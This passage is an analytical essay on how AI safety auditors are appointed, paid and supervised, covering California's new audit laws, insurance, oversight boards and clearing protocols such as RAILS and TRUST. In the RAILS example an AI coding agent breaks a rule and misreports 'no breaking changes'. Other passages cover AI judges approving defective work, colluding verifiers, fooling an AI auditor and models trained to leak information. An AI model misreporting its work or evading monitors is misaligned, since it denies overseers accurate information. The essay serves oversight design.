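Supporters also cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private company whose safety mark appears on billions of products and whose customers are the manufacturers. Weil replies that UL started in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, but they have reason to want honest ones because a dangerous toaster would usually burn the person who bought it. An AI agent that attacks a company's network, by contrast, may hurt neither its developer nor the customer using it. Scholl thinks some customers might prefer a developer with a lenient IVO, because that developer could spend more of its effort on features.

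A government could assign IVOs at random instead of letting developers choose them. Scholl objects that this would remove the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. That would be true if every IVO got the same amount of work however well it audits. But a government could assign more audits to IVOs that find more deliberately planted faults, or whose findings hold up when someone repeats the work. IVOs would then compete to be accurate rather than to please developers. However, a few audits a year would give the government little information for ranking them.

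The legal protection that comes with a certificate can cause harm even if the IVO is honest. Suppose a safeguard that the IVO does not require would cost Larkspur $10 million and reduce the damages it expects to pay by $30 million. Without legal protection, Larkspur would install it. If a certificate protected Larkspur from those damages completely, the safeguard would save it nothing. Weil therefore argues that legal protection replaces a broad reason to reduce risk with a narrow reason to do whatever earns the protection. Weaker protection does less harm. If the certificate reduced damages by 30%, the safeguard would still save Larkspur $21 million, so Larkspur would still install it. But weaker protection also gives developers less reason to volunteer for an audit.

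### What California enacted

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 into law on 9 September 2026, according to the legislative record in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The same record shows that the state Senate accepted the final amendments by 37 votes to none on 30 August. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* also reported the signing. Weil's essay describes the bill as having failed, but it was published on 29 July, six weeks before the signing.

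Weil was criticising a version that would have shielded developers from liability if they met standards set by a private body accredited by the attorney general. Another version, analysed by a committee of the California State Assembly, would have created a commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards. The enacted law contains neither the liability shield nor the commission. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

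Under the law, the state's Government Operations Agency designates IVOs. Applicants must show their expertise and describe the tests they propose to use. An IVO may charge the developer "reasonable market rates", but the fee cannot depend on the result, and the IVO must reach its conclusions free from the developer's control. The agency must write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation, and must consider conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports and weak cybersecurity when writing them.

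The law differs from the model that Hadfield, Clark and Fathom proposed. The agency approves auditors for their expertise and independence, but the law does not require it to set safety outcomes that certified developers must achieve. The law also does not require anyone to hire an IVO. It sets no limit on how much of an IVO's income can come from one developer, although the agency could add a limit to its criteria.

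SB 813 also requires the agency to accept earlier audits where practicable, if they meet the law's requirements. According to Mondaq, this should save money for companies that already have reports such as SOC 2, though such reports would not qualify automatically. But the provision could let a developer submit its most favourable existing report. The agency could prevent this by requiring applicants to list every comparable audit from the past few years, including those they abandoned.

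California's other law, AB 1405, covers any auditor who checks whether an AI system's controls comply with state law. From 2029, these auditors must register with the same agency. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars them from an audit if they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. A reasonable audit fee does not count as such an interest. They also cannot audit their own work or assign anyone to an audit who held a position of responsibility in the relevant part of the developer's business during the previous 12 months.

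The rule on auditors moving to developers is weaker. An earlier draft would have stopped auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after an audit. The enacted version bars an individual from seeking or accepting such a job only while taking part in the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for Larkspur could apply the day after signing the report.

AB 1405 does more to reveal an audit's limits. It requires the report to describe anything in scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in evidence or access. In the invented audit of Larkspur, Fenwick would have had to mention the monitoring logs it never saw. But attacks from several accounts fell outside the agreed scope, so the report might not have had to mention them. The auditor gives the report to the developer, and the law does not require either of them to publish it.

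Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and auditors cannot punish employees who do so. The agency may then investigate, and can remove the auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to correct the problem. The law does not require the agency to inspect audits that nobody has complained about. A system that relies on complaints can miss many violations, as New York City's experience with hiring software showed. The client of a lenient auditor has no reason to complain, and the people at risk may never see the report. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

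On 18 September, Newsom set earlier deadlines for much of this work in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cites attempts by AI agents to defeat security protocols. The agency must now publish its criteria for IVOs by May 2027 instead of January 2028, and open the registry in 2027 instead of 2029.

### Laws elsewhere

Illinois's legislature has gone further than California by passing SB 315, the first state measure to require annual independent audits of the most advanced models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). Connecticut's new AI law sets up a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Weil reports that their certificates would help companies in court but not protect them completely. Virginia has told a state commission to study the IVO approach.

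Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress in July 2026. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs, which would audit how the developers manage risk and report to federal overseers. Weil says that developers would typically choose and pay the IVOs under the federal bill, as they would in Connecticut. Because audits would be compulsory, a developer could no longer avoid a strict auditor by having no audit. Auditors would have a guaranteed market but would still need to please the developers who hire them.

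The European Union has long used private "notified bodies" to check products such as medical devices. National authorities designate these bodies, and manufacturers choose and pay them. The EU's AI Act of 2024 extends the arrangement to some high-risk AI systems, although the providers of many such systems may do the check themselves. To limit ratings shopping, the Act requires a provider to declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body, and a body that refuses an approval has to inform the others. California's laws have no equivalent rules. Notified bodies do not certify general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that the EU's code of practice describes situations that call for independent assessments of these models.

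| Law or bill | Status in late 2026 | What it requires or offers | Main rule on auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed | Courts can consider a voluntary audit | The fee cannot depend on the result |
| California AB 1405 | Signed | Does not require an audit | Auditors must register and avoid specified conflicts |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed | Annual audits of the most advanced models | The auditor must be an independent third party |
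| Connecticut's pilot | Enacted | A certificate helps a company in court | The state may approve up to five IVOs |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced | The largest developers must hire an IVO | IVOs need a licence and report to federal overseers |
| EU AI Act | Enacted | Outside checks of some high-risk systems | Notified bodies tell one another about refusals |

### What California's expert group recommended

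Newsom's order also asked experts to recommend stronger rules by 16 November. The group had four members, including Hadfield, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The rules recommended in the resulting report would require independent testing during training, development and deployment, with the state setting the baseline standards.

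The report also recommends that California license IVOs and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or technical expertise. It asks the state to consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, though only to consider it, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. This takes up the main complaint of critics of licensed verifiers, that developers can choose who verifies them. The group behind the report includes one of the originators of the licensed-verifier model. A month earlier, METR's Rif Saurous had told a state Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies.

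Another recommendation is that IVOs give the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The regulator could then read anything a developer removed from the public version. The report also recommends a surcharge on audit fees, which would fund CalCompute, the state's planned public computing service, rather than auditors. If the surcharge were a percentage of the fee, it would slightly widen the price gap between a thorough audit and a quick one. The recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature adopts them.

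### Paying auditors from a shared fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that each AI company pay 0.05% of what it invests in general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. In mid-2025, they put the leading companies' capital spending at between $19 billion and $100 billion, so each would have owed roughly $10 million to $50 million. They compare this to what large American companies pay their financial auditors.

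An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society groups. It would set minimum requirements for assessors, such as good internal security and a record of testing AI systems for weaknesses, and would approve a list of methods. It would replace a company's assessors after a fixed period. Assessors could report attempted interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, could provide the initial funding and bring the founding members together.

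This would break the direct link between an auditor's verdict and its next fee. If Fenwick failed Larkspur's model, Larkspur could not withhold Fenwick's payment in response, and Fenwick's next job might be auditing another developer. But contributions would be voluntary, so a large contributor could put pressure on the whole fund. Suppose three companies invest $19 billion, $60 billion and $100 billion. They would contribute $9.5 million, $30 million and $50 million, and the fund would lose 56% of its income if the largest one left. A fund manager who feared this might avoid appointing assessors that company disliked. A compulsory levy would remove the threat, but it would require a law.

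A shared fund also leaves the developer in charge of access. OpenAI restricted Transluce's access even though Transluce took no payment. A list of approved methods could lead every assessor to miss the same fault, so the fund could reserve part of its budget for assessors who propose methods that are not on the list.

### Having a public body assign the auditor

A public body could keep a pool of qualified auditors and assign one to each developer, much as Gujarat's regulator did with pollution auditors. The proposed board for assigning credit rating agencies would have worked similarly. The developer could still pay, ideally a fixed fee through the public body, but could not reward an auditor by hiring it again.

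Developers would need some right to object to an assigned auditor, who might have a real conflict of interest or poor security, but they could use that right to get the auditor they want. Suppose a developer knows which one of the five auditors in a pool is lenient. With random assignment and no objections, it gets that auditor 20% of the time. If it can reject one assigned auditor without giving a reason, its chance rises to 40%, and with two rejections to 60%. The public body would therefore have to require evidence for each objection and decide on it independently. It could also give auditors security clearance in advance, so that a developer could not raise security concerns only about the auditors it feared.

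With so few auditors, the assignment may be easy to predict anyway. If two of the five have conflicts and two more are busy, only one is available. Assignments lasting several years would give auditors more time to learn how a developer works, and the developer still could not reward them with a renewal.

The public body could also come under pressure. The American government's centre for testing AI has no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It has also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the news agency that a White House office had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some critics feared that the centre might soften its findings to suit the industry, while others thought that closer ties to the president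 could bring it more influence and money. There is no proof that anyone has changed a finding. But if politicians can replace the person who assigns auditors, a developer may try to influence the politicians instead of the auditor. Assigning auditors by a published random draw from a public list would make such influence easier to detect.

### Checking the auditors

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and her colleagues proposed an oversight board for AI auditors in *Outsider Oversight* (2022), drawing on how other industries supervise audits. Brundage and colleagues developed the idea in January 2026, recommending a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that inspects American accounting firms. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

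Unlike California's registry, such a board could inspect audits routinely, without waiting for a complaint. It could read the working papers, repeat some of the tests and compare how often different auditors pass similar systems. The developer would still choose and pay the auditor, but a lenient auditor would be more likely to be caught. The evidence on foreign accounting firms suggests that inspection can improve audits even when clients still pay for them. How the board itself is funded also matters. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies to help pay for research on audit quality, together with philanthropists, investors and insurers. Company funding is less of a problem when the company cannot withdraw it after an unwelcome finding.

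Brundage and colleagues also propose safeguards for auditors, who would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for an auditor who accepts easier conditions. People would have to wait before moving between AI companies and auditors in either direction, which goes further than California's law. The paper calls for urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but does not make any one payment model a condition of independence. Its many contributors include Weil, Ball and a member of Fathom's staff, who disagree about payment, and the paper states that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

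Other safeguards limit the developer's control over what the auditor examines. Auditors would assess the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and could change the scope when they found something unexpected. They would define their own criteria instead of checking only the measures the company had selected. Boards, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report even if the public got a shorter one. Each conclusion would state the conditions under which it held and would lapse when those conditions changed, so a pass for Larkspur's model in March would not count for a version with different safeguards in June.

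Readers also need to know how much an audit could have found. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | What it involves | How soon it could be used |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best current practice, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Now, as a baseline for all advanced developers |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
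| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, and a wider range of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out any deception by the company that would matter to the result | Not yet feasible |

Publishing the level would make it harder for a developer to present a brief test as a full audit. It would also show the limits of even a good audit, since none feasible today could rule out serious deception by the developer. The levels measure how much evidence supports a conclusion, and Brundage and colleagues treat the auditor's independence as a separate requirement. An auditor with excellent access could still write a lenient report to win the developer's next contract.

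### Making an insurer pay for mistakes

Weil would solve the problem of payment by requiring AI developers to buy liability insurance. The insurer would assess a developer's risk and pay for harm the developer caused, up to the limit of the policy. An insurer that underestimated the risk would lose money on claims, and one that overestimated it would lose the client. The insurer could hire the same experts as an IVO or contract the evaluation out to a specialist firm.

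Policies would normally run for a year and cover the whole developer. A major change, such as a new training run or releasing a model for anyone to download, would trigger a fresh assessment. Between assessments, the insurer would keep monitoring because its money would still be at risk. It could refuse to continue the cover unless the developer fixed a fault, and could charge more when the developer's systems were hard to evaluate. Larkspur would therefore pay more if it hid the monitoring logs, even though hiding them might help it pass an ordinary audit.

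The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims. Weil argues that this requires less knowledge of AI than supervising IVOs. Insurers have also priced new risks, including satellite launches and nuclear reactors, before they had much data. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, though the losses it covers are much smaller than those that worry safety researchers.

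The developer would still choose the insurer, so it could shop for the lowest estimate of its risk, as bond issuers shopped for the highest rating. Unlike a rating agency, an insurer that wins business by underestimating the risk eventually loses money on claims. Experienced insurers add a margin to their quotes for this reason, but where large claims are rare, they could take years to learn how much to add.

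Insurance works much less well for extreme losses, as Weil acknowledges, because an insurer cannot lose more than the policy limit or its own capital. Suppose Larkspur's policy pays up to $2 billion. One fault adds a 4% chance each year of a $500 million loss, which costs the insurer an average of $20 million a year. Another adds a 0.1% chance each year of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Its expected harm is $1 billion a year, fifty times that of the first fault, but it costs the insurer an average of only $2 million a year. An insurer that based its premium on its own expected losses would charge a tenth as much for the more dangerous fault.

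Weil suggests several ways to deal with these losses. All leading developers could share liability for a catastrophe that any one of them caused, as American nuclear operators do for reactor accidents. If five developers had $200 billion each, up to $1 trillion would be available instead of $200 billion. That is still far less than the estimated $16 trillion that COVID-19 cost the United States. The government could cover part of the remainder, as it does for terrorism, but an insurer has little reason to investigate losses that the government will pay. Courts could also award punitive damages after a near miss. If an incident had one chance in 1,000 of causing a $1 trillion loss, damages of $1 billion would make the developer pay for the risk while it still had the money.

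Weil also argues that many precautions reduce both small and large losses, because better containment would help to prevent small break-ins as well as large ones. This is plausible for containment and security, but less convincing for a danger that causes no small losses first, such as a model that behaves well until it can do serious damage. Weil would therefore keep public oversight of the risks that premiums do not reflect. He would also make insurers disclose their assessments and hold them liable for false ones.

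### How the designs compare

The table lists each design separately, but governments could combine them. For example, a levy could fund audits that a public body assigns, while an oversight board repeats some of the work. None of these designs guarantees auditors access to the developer's models and staff, which would require a separate legal right.

| Design | Influence it closes or reduces | Influence it leaves open | Problem it can create |
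|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed IVOs that developers choose and pay | Hiring an unqualified auditor | Ratings shopping, repeat fees, control of scope and access | If certificates limit liability, developers may do only what earns one |
| California's two laws | Auditing one's own work, job offers during the audit and, for IVOs, fees that depend on a pass | Choice of auditor, repeat fees, job offers after the audit, unpublished reports | Developers may reuse their most favourable earlier audits |
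| A shared fund that selects and pays | Ratings shopping, fees from the audited developer | Control of access, side payments | Large contributors can threaten to leave if payment is voluntary |
| Assignment by a public body | Ratings shopping, hopes of being rehired | Control of access, bribes after the assignment | Developers may lobby the body or misuse objections |
| An oversight board | Careless or dishonest work, if the board repeats tests | Choice of auditor, repeat fees, control of access | Common standards can spread one blind spot to every auditor |
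| Mandatory insurance | Leniency about losses that the insurer would pay | Leniency about losses beyond the insurer's means | Developers may pick the insurer that most underestimates the risk |
| The safeguards of Brundage and colleagues | Hidden financial ties, easier terms for friendly auditors, quick moves between employers | Payment by the developer, until someone adopts an alternative | Waiting periods shrink an already small pool of experts |

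## Systems that combine several verdicts into one decision

The proposals and laws so far deal with who appoints, pays and supervises AI auditors, but they mostly don't say what should happen when one auditor passes a model, another fails it and a third cannot see enough to decide. Someone has to combine those verdicts into a single decision, and a developer that can influence this step has less need to influence the auditors.

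In clearing, a body that is not a party uses a fixed procedure to turn several verdicts and their evidence into one binding decision. The word comes from finance, where a clearing house stands between traders and decides how much security each must provide and what happens if one defaults. A clearing body for AI audits would collect reports from several verifiers and issue a decision that a regulator, insurer or customer could act on.

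An auditor examines a system and reports on it, and a certifier declares that a system meets a standard, but neither has to reconcile its conclusion with anyone else's. Averaging scores combines several conclusions, but it can hide a serious problem that only one verifier found. If three verifiers give a model 9, 9 and 3 out of 10 for safety, the average is 7, so the model would pass a threshold of 6 even if the 3 came from the only verifier that broke the model's safeguards. A rule requiring every kind of verifier to approve would stop this model. Clearing includes such a rule, and also specifies which evidence counts, who can challenge the result and when it becomes final.

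### How RAILS reaches a decision

RAILS, which de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan published in June 2026, is a detailed specification for clearing. Both work for Evolutionairy AI, a Toronto company developing the system, so they have an interest in its success. They wrote it for transactions in which an AI agent acts for someone, for example by writing code or buying goods, not for audits of AI developers.

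In the main example, a company offers an AI coding agent $1,500 to fix a bug that charges customers twice. Before work starts, both sides sign a record of the task, the rules, the evidence required and the weakest kind of evidence that can justify payment. One rule forbids adding outside software without approval. The agent fixes the bug but adds an outside package, then reports that there were "no breaking changes".

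The evidence goes into a signed record that labels each item by type. Six verifiers examine the record separately, and each must state its verdict, its confidence and the items it relied on. A simple program detects the forbidden package and returns a fail, while a human reviewer misses it. An AI judge accepts the agent's report and returns a pass, but lists that report as evidence it relied on. The parties had agreed that payment required records from secure hardware, so the AI judge's vote is not counted.

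The procedure then finds that the agent did the work but broke a rule. It releases $1,300 of the fee, withholds $200 to pay for removing the package, and holds the agent's $500 deposit for a day in case of an appeal.

It is not obvious how the fail prevailed, because the standard rule in RAILS is a majority vote weighted by each verifier's past reliability, and four of the five verdicts that counted were passes. The example seems to need a further rule that lets a specialist verifier decide the question it was chosen to check. An AI audit would need a written rule of this kind, because a verifier that finds a rare fault will often be outnumbered.

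An appeal sends the case back to the verifiers with any new evidence, and they must decide again. The result becomes final once the evidence is strong enough, the combined confidence is high enough, no conflict between verifiers remains and the time for appeals has run out. Until then, any payment must be reversible. Releasing an AI model is harder to reverse. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one that people have already downloaded.

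### The minimum standard of evidence

RAILS sorts evidence into six classes. The last column below is an illustration of what each class might include in an AI audit.

| Class | What it contains | Possible example in an AI audit |
|---|---|---|
| SELF | An unverified report by the party under examination | A developer's summary of its own safety tests |
| SIGN | A record signed by that party | Logs that the developer keeps and signs |
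| WIT | A statement signed by an outside witness | An assessor's account of a test she watched |
| REC | A signed receipt from an outside system with no interest in the result | A cloud company's record of when a model ran |
| ATT | A record from secure hardware that can show which program produced it | Results of tests run inside a sealed computer |
| PROOF | A mathematical proof that a computation was correct | Proof that a particular model gave a particular answer |

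The classes are ordered from weakest to strongest, except that WIT and REC are not ranked against each other, because a witness and a receipt establish different things. The parties choose a minimum class, called the floor. A verdict is only as strong as the weakest item it relies on, so a verifier that relied on even one item below the floor loses its vote.

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan call their central guarantee soundness:

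Emit(*S*) ⟹ cls(*B*) ⪰ *φ*.

Here *S* is a financial instruction, such as an instruction to release a fee. *B* is all the evidence the counted verifiers say they relied on, cls(*B*) is its class, and *φ* is the floor. The procedure never issues a financial instruction unless the class of that evidence meets the floor.

The formula alone guarantees less than it seems to, because the strongest evidence in *B* can determine *B*'s class. One record from secure hardware would satisfy an ATT floor even if all the other evidence were worthless. The protection comes from the earlier step, which removes verifiers who relied on weak evidence. The paper acknowledges that the proof follows immediately from its definitions.

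A sound decision can still be wrong, because a verifier can misread good evidence and a corrupt operator of secure hardware can issue false records. The soundness guarantee itself fails if someone mislabels an item, a verifier lies about what it relied on, or one party slips a lower floor into the agreement than the other intended. The procedure also judges only what the agreement covers. Larkspur's contract with Fenwick covered conversations with a single user, so a clearing body working from it could follow every rule and still pass a model that an attacker with several accounts can break. The people at risk from an AI model do not sign the agreement, so a regulator would have to set the scope and the floor for them.

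### What the RAILS tests found

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan tested the floor on 180 invented cases in which an agent claimed to have finished a task. They asked nine AI models to judge the claims, first alone and then as verifiers within RAILS. When the only evidence was the agent's own report, the models working alone approved between 0% and 96.7% of the defective work. The four models that approved none of it also rejected at least half of the legitimate work. In thirty pairs of cases that differed only in whether the work was sound, no model approved the sound version more often than the defective one. The models that seemed careful were rejecting more claims without detecting which ones were false.

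In RAILS, none of the defective work got through, because the floor is designed to exclude an agent's unsupported report. The same design can block transactions when evidence is thin. In a simulated market of that kind, a fixed floor at the level of secure hardware rejected everything, and lowering the floor for small transactions raised the share that cleared to 40.7%. The paper also reports no breach of the floor in about 1.23 million simulated events under attack, but describes this as a check that the program follows its specification. RAILS has not yet been tested on real transactions.

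In another group of cases, only an informal, unsigned note revealed the defect. RAILS approved none of the defective work, but only because it abstained. Claude Opus 4.8, working alone, read the notes and caught the defect in all but one case.

This is a serious problem for AI audits, where the best evidence of a fault may be a remark from a worried engineer. Suppose two verifiers pass a model on the basis of secure test results that do not cover the fault, and a third fails it because of the engineer's warning. Under the rule as written, the third verifier loses its vote, the model passes, and the soundness property still holds. A regulator could avoid this by applying the evidence floor only to passes. Weaker evidence of a fault would then delay the decision until someone had investigated, but would not be enough for a final fail.

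### How RAILS treats colluding verifiers

A verifier that has agreed to pass a system can make its verdict look properly supported by claiming to have relied on secure test results that it never opened. RAILS counters this by rotating verifiers, so that the same verifier and agent are seldom paired, and by checking a sample of past cases to see whether the declared evidence could support the verdict. It also records each verifier's decisions and looks for patterns that differ from other verifiers'.

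De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan acknowledge that none of their three measures "catches a single colluding event"; the measures are meant to make repeated collusion expensive. In their simulation, checking 2% of cases took a median of about 547 rounds to expose collusion, and checking 40% took about 46. If each round were one AI audit and a clearing body handled 20 a year, detection would take about 27 years at the lower rate and more than two at the higher one. That delay may be tolerable for small purchases, but wrongly passing even one dangerous AI model could cause great harm long before a pattern appeared.

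Comparing verifiers with their peers can also cast suspicion on an unusually good one, so a clearing body should repeat the disputed test before treating disagreement as a sign of dishonesty. Even honest verifiers may leave a client's influence out of their declarations of evidence, since the accounting experiments suggest that people can be biased by a client without knowing it.

### Deposits and sealed votes in TRUST

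*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network that checks the written reasoning of AI systems. The network breaks the reasoning into small pieces and divides them among three tiers of auditors. Programs check calculations, AI models check ordinary reasoning, and human experts handle the hardest or most sensitive pieces and settle disputes. Each piece normally goes to only one tier, so the different kinds of auditor mostly don't check one another's work.

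Auditors put down a deposit to take part. The network picks them at random, but a larger deposit gives an auditor a better chance of selection and a heavier vote. A piece passes if auditors holding about two-thirds of the deposits on the panel approve it. A wealthy developer could therefore gain influence by secretly funding some of the auditors' deposits.

Votes are sealed until everyone has voted. Each auditor feeds its vote and a random number into a function that produces a code, and submits only the code. After the deadline, each auditor reveals its vote and number, and anyone can check that they produce the same code. Without the random number, an observer could work out the codes for "pass" and "fail" and read the votes early. This method prevents auditors from copying a published vote or changing their own, but they can still agree on a verdict beforehand, and a developer can still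 tell one auditor what another has found.

The network rewards auditors who agree with the final result and sometimes fines those who don't. In the paper's example, agreement earns 6 units, and an auditor with the worst reputation has a 50% chance of losing 8 for disagreeing. If most of the panel has agreed to approve a faulty answer, an honest auditor with that reputation would earn 6 by joining them and lose 4 on average by dissenting. The deposits therefore help only while most of the panel is honest. The design also includes planted cases with known answers, which could expose a dishonest majority if the auditors cannot tell which cases are planted.

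The paper's statistical argument has problems as well. It assumes that auditors make independent errors and that AI auditors are never dishonest. In one example, five human experts each have a 10% chance of being dishonest, and the honest ones are right 70% of the time. At least four must vote correctly. Huang and colleagues put the chance of this at 84.7%, but each expert has only a 63% chance of voting correctly, so the chance is

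5 × 0.63⁴ × 0.37 + 0.63⁵ ≈ 39%.

In experiments on several AI models and standard test questions, the system reportedly reached 72.4% accuracy, 4% to 18% better than other methods, and withstood the corruption of 20% of its auditors. The evaluation also included studies with 30 people. These tests concern the reasoning behind individual answers, so they offer little evidence about auditing a company.

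### An agreed AI auditor inside secure hardware

Every extra verifier is another organisation that could leak a developer's secrets. TRUST limits this risk by showing each auditor only its own piece of the reasoning and a little context. However, some faults are visible only when someone looks at all the pieces together, and an attacker who splits a job among several accounts relies on this weakness.

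An AI model could also read the confidential records inside secure hardware. AVERI's pilot with Google used similar hardware to hide test questions from the developer, but here the AI model would act as the auditor. The developer and an outside auditor first sign a plan that specifies the model, its instructions, the records it will read and the answers it may give. The hardware can then show that it is running the agreed program, and it releases only one of the permitted answers. If the program answers one yes-or-no question a week, it can reveal at most 52 such answers a year, whatever it has read.

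If the AI auditor wrongly reports a violation, the developer can submit more evidence inside the same hardware. A dishonest developer could keep appealing with new explanations until the auditor accepted one. A public log of every appeal would reveal this without exposing the records.

A public prototype can run example tasks from start to finish, but it isn't ready for regular use. The AI auditor could also be manipulated. If anyone can download the model, the developer can practise on an identical copy until it finds wording that fools the auditor. If the model is secret, the developer has to worry that the model's makers have trained it to leak information through its answers. Using several models from different makers and releasing only the majority's answer would make such leaks harder.

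The hardware also can't show that the records are complete. A developer could connect it to one set of logs and keep the incriminating ones elsewhere, so human auditors would have to return regularly to check what it was connected to.

### One model release, from claim to expiry

Suppose Larkspur submits its next model to a public clearing body. The events and numbers below are invented, as is any step without a named source.

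Larkspur and the regulator first sign a statement of the claim the verifiers will test, which is that criminals using up to 50 accounts cannot get the model to break into a set of protected networks. The idea of a signed statement comes from RAILS, but RAILS would let the parties set the scope and the minimum evidence required, while here the regulator sets both.

The clearing body then forms a panel by drawing one name from each of three public lists, which cover four audit firms, three insurers and two public institutes. TRUST also draws auditors at random, but the clearing body ignores deposits and gives every qualified verifier of the same kind an equal chance. There are 24 possible panels, so Larkspur can't know in advance which verifiers to court, although it might try to stay on good terms with all nine. The draw selects the audit firm Fenwick, along with an insurer and an institute,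 and a compulsory levy pays for all three.

After six weeks, the verifiers submit sealed verdicts, as in TRUST. Fenwick and the insurer pass the model, but the institute fails it because splitting an attack among 40 accounts got past the safeguards. The model would pass by simple majority, but the clearing body requires all three kinds of verifier to approve, so the dissent blocks the pass and leads to a back-check.

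The institute that was not on the panel spends two weeks repeating the attack on a preserved copy of the model, and the attack succeeds in seven of ten attempts. Like Gujarat's experiment, which used randomly chosen back-checks, the clearing body also repeats part of the audit for one in five unanimous passes, because a panel that Larkspur had bribed, or one with a shared blind spot, would produce no dissent to investigate.

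Larkspur appeals with new evidence that the test copy was missing the monitoring that looks for attacks across accounts. As in RAILS, the case goes back to the verifiers because there is new evidence. The objection is fair, so the two institutes repeat the attack with the monitoring switched on. The attack still succeeds in two of ten attempts, so the fail stands. The appeal has taken three weeks.

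A public advocate can also appeal on behalf of people whom the model might harm. RAILS allows only the parties to appeal. In an AI audit, that rule would correct wrongful fails but not wrongful passes, since a developer has no reason to challenge a pass.

Larkspur spends eight weeks repairing the model, then returns to the same panel. Drawing a new panel would give Larkspur another chance to find one that misses the fault. The three verifiers take three weeks to test the repaired model, and all pass it.

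The clearing body lets Larkspur correct factual errors, then publishes each verifier's signed verdict, the earlier fail and the result of the appeal. It gives the regulator the full report and removes dangerous details from the public one. These safeguards follow Brundage and colleagues.

The pass applies to one version of the model with specified safeguards and monitoring. It would lapse if Larkspur switched off the monitoring across accounts, even if the model stayed the same. Brundage and colleagues propose this kind of automatic lapse and warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They would use automated monitoring for fast changes, such as altered settings, and new reviews after major releases or serious incidents. Periodic reviews would cover slower-moving matters, such as a company's safety culture. In this example the pass also expires after six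 months, because attackers may have found new methods by then. A public register shows whether the pass is still valid, so customers do not have to rely on an old certificate.

### Capture, deadlock, delay and secrecy

A clearing body can become the easiest target for corruption. In the earlier example, bribing all three verifiers would cost Larkspur $85 million. If Larkspur already knew of a lenient panel, and an official who controls the draw would rig it for $10 million, Larkspur could get an undeserved pass for far less. An official who classifies evidence could do similar damage by labeling Larkspur's own logs as records from secure hardware.

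The body should therefore have as little discretion as possible. Verifiers can publish their own signed verdicts so officials can't misreport them. Outsiders can check a draw if the body publishes the method and the lists in advance. In TRUST, a program on a public ledger counts the votes. This would make miscounting difficult, but somebody still has to write and update the program and decide who qualifies as an expert.

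RAILS leaves several of these questions open, including who registers verifiers and who settles disputes about their records. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan describe their clearing function as neutral, but their design uses a scoring tool they developed as the routine first verifier. A clearing body for AI audits should not supply any of the verdicts it combines, because it would then be judging the reliability of its own product.

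When verifiers deadlock, RAILS can bring in a human arbiter, whose verdict counts as one more vote, and can close the case as unverifiable if the dispute remains. A regulator would have to decide whether a developer may release a model after its case is closed this way. Allowing release would give the developer a reason to withhold evidence until nobody can reach a conclusion, while blocking it would let a stubborn verifier keep a sound model off the market. A back-check can settle whether an attack works, but it can't settle questions of judgement, such as whether a company has enough safety staff. For those, a named official could decide by a fixed date and publish the reasons, with no release in the meantime. Both sides would put pressure on that official, but the public would know who had made the decision.

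Larkspur's faulty model took 22 weeks to clear, including eight for repairs. Even a sound model would wait six weeks for testing and perhaps two more for appeals. At $10 million a week, an eight-week wait would cost Larkspur $80 million in delayed sales, the same as the repair in the original example. Verifiers could save time by starting before the model is finished, though late changes might force them to repeat some tests. The body could also replace verifiers who miss a deadline, but it should never treat a missed deadline as a pass.

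RAILS reduces delay by matching the checks to the stakes. A small purchase may need only one automated verifier, while the most dangerous transactions need a full panel, a human arbiter, a large deposit and a longer wait. An AI clearing body could likewise give minor updates a short review and send major releases to the full panel. A developer might split a major change into minor updates to avoid the full panel, so the body would have to compare each update with the last version the panel tested.

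Confidentiality becomes harder to protect as the process becomes more thorough. Counting the back-checker and the public advocate, five outside organisations may see Larkspur's evidence. They could do the most sensitive work on Larkspur's premises or inside secure hardware, and the clearing body could vet their staff before the draw. But the advocate needs to see the full report, because the redacted version may omit the fact that would justify an appeal. The verifiers also need a way to use what employees tell them without naming the source to the developer. Under the evidence floor, an anonymous warning could not decide the case, but the verifiers could use it to choose which test to run.
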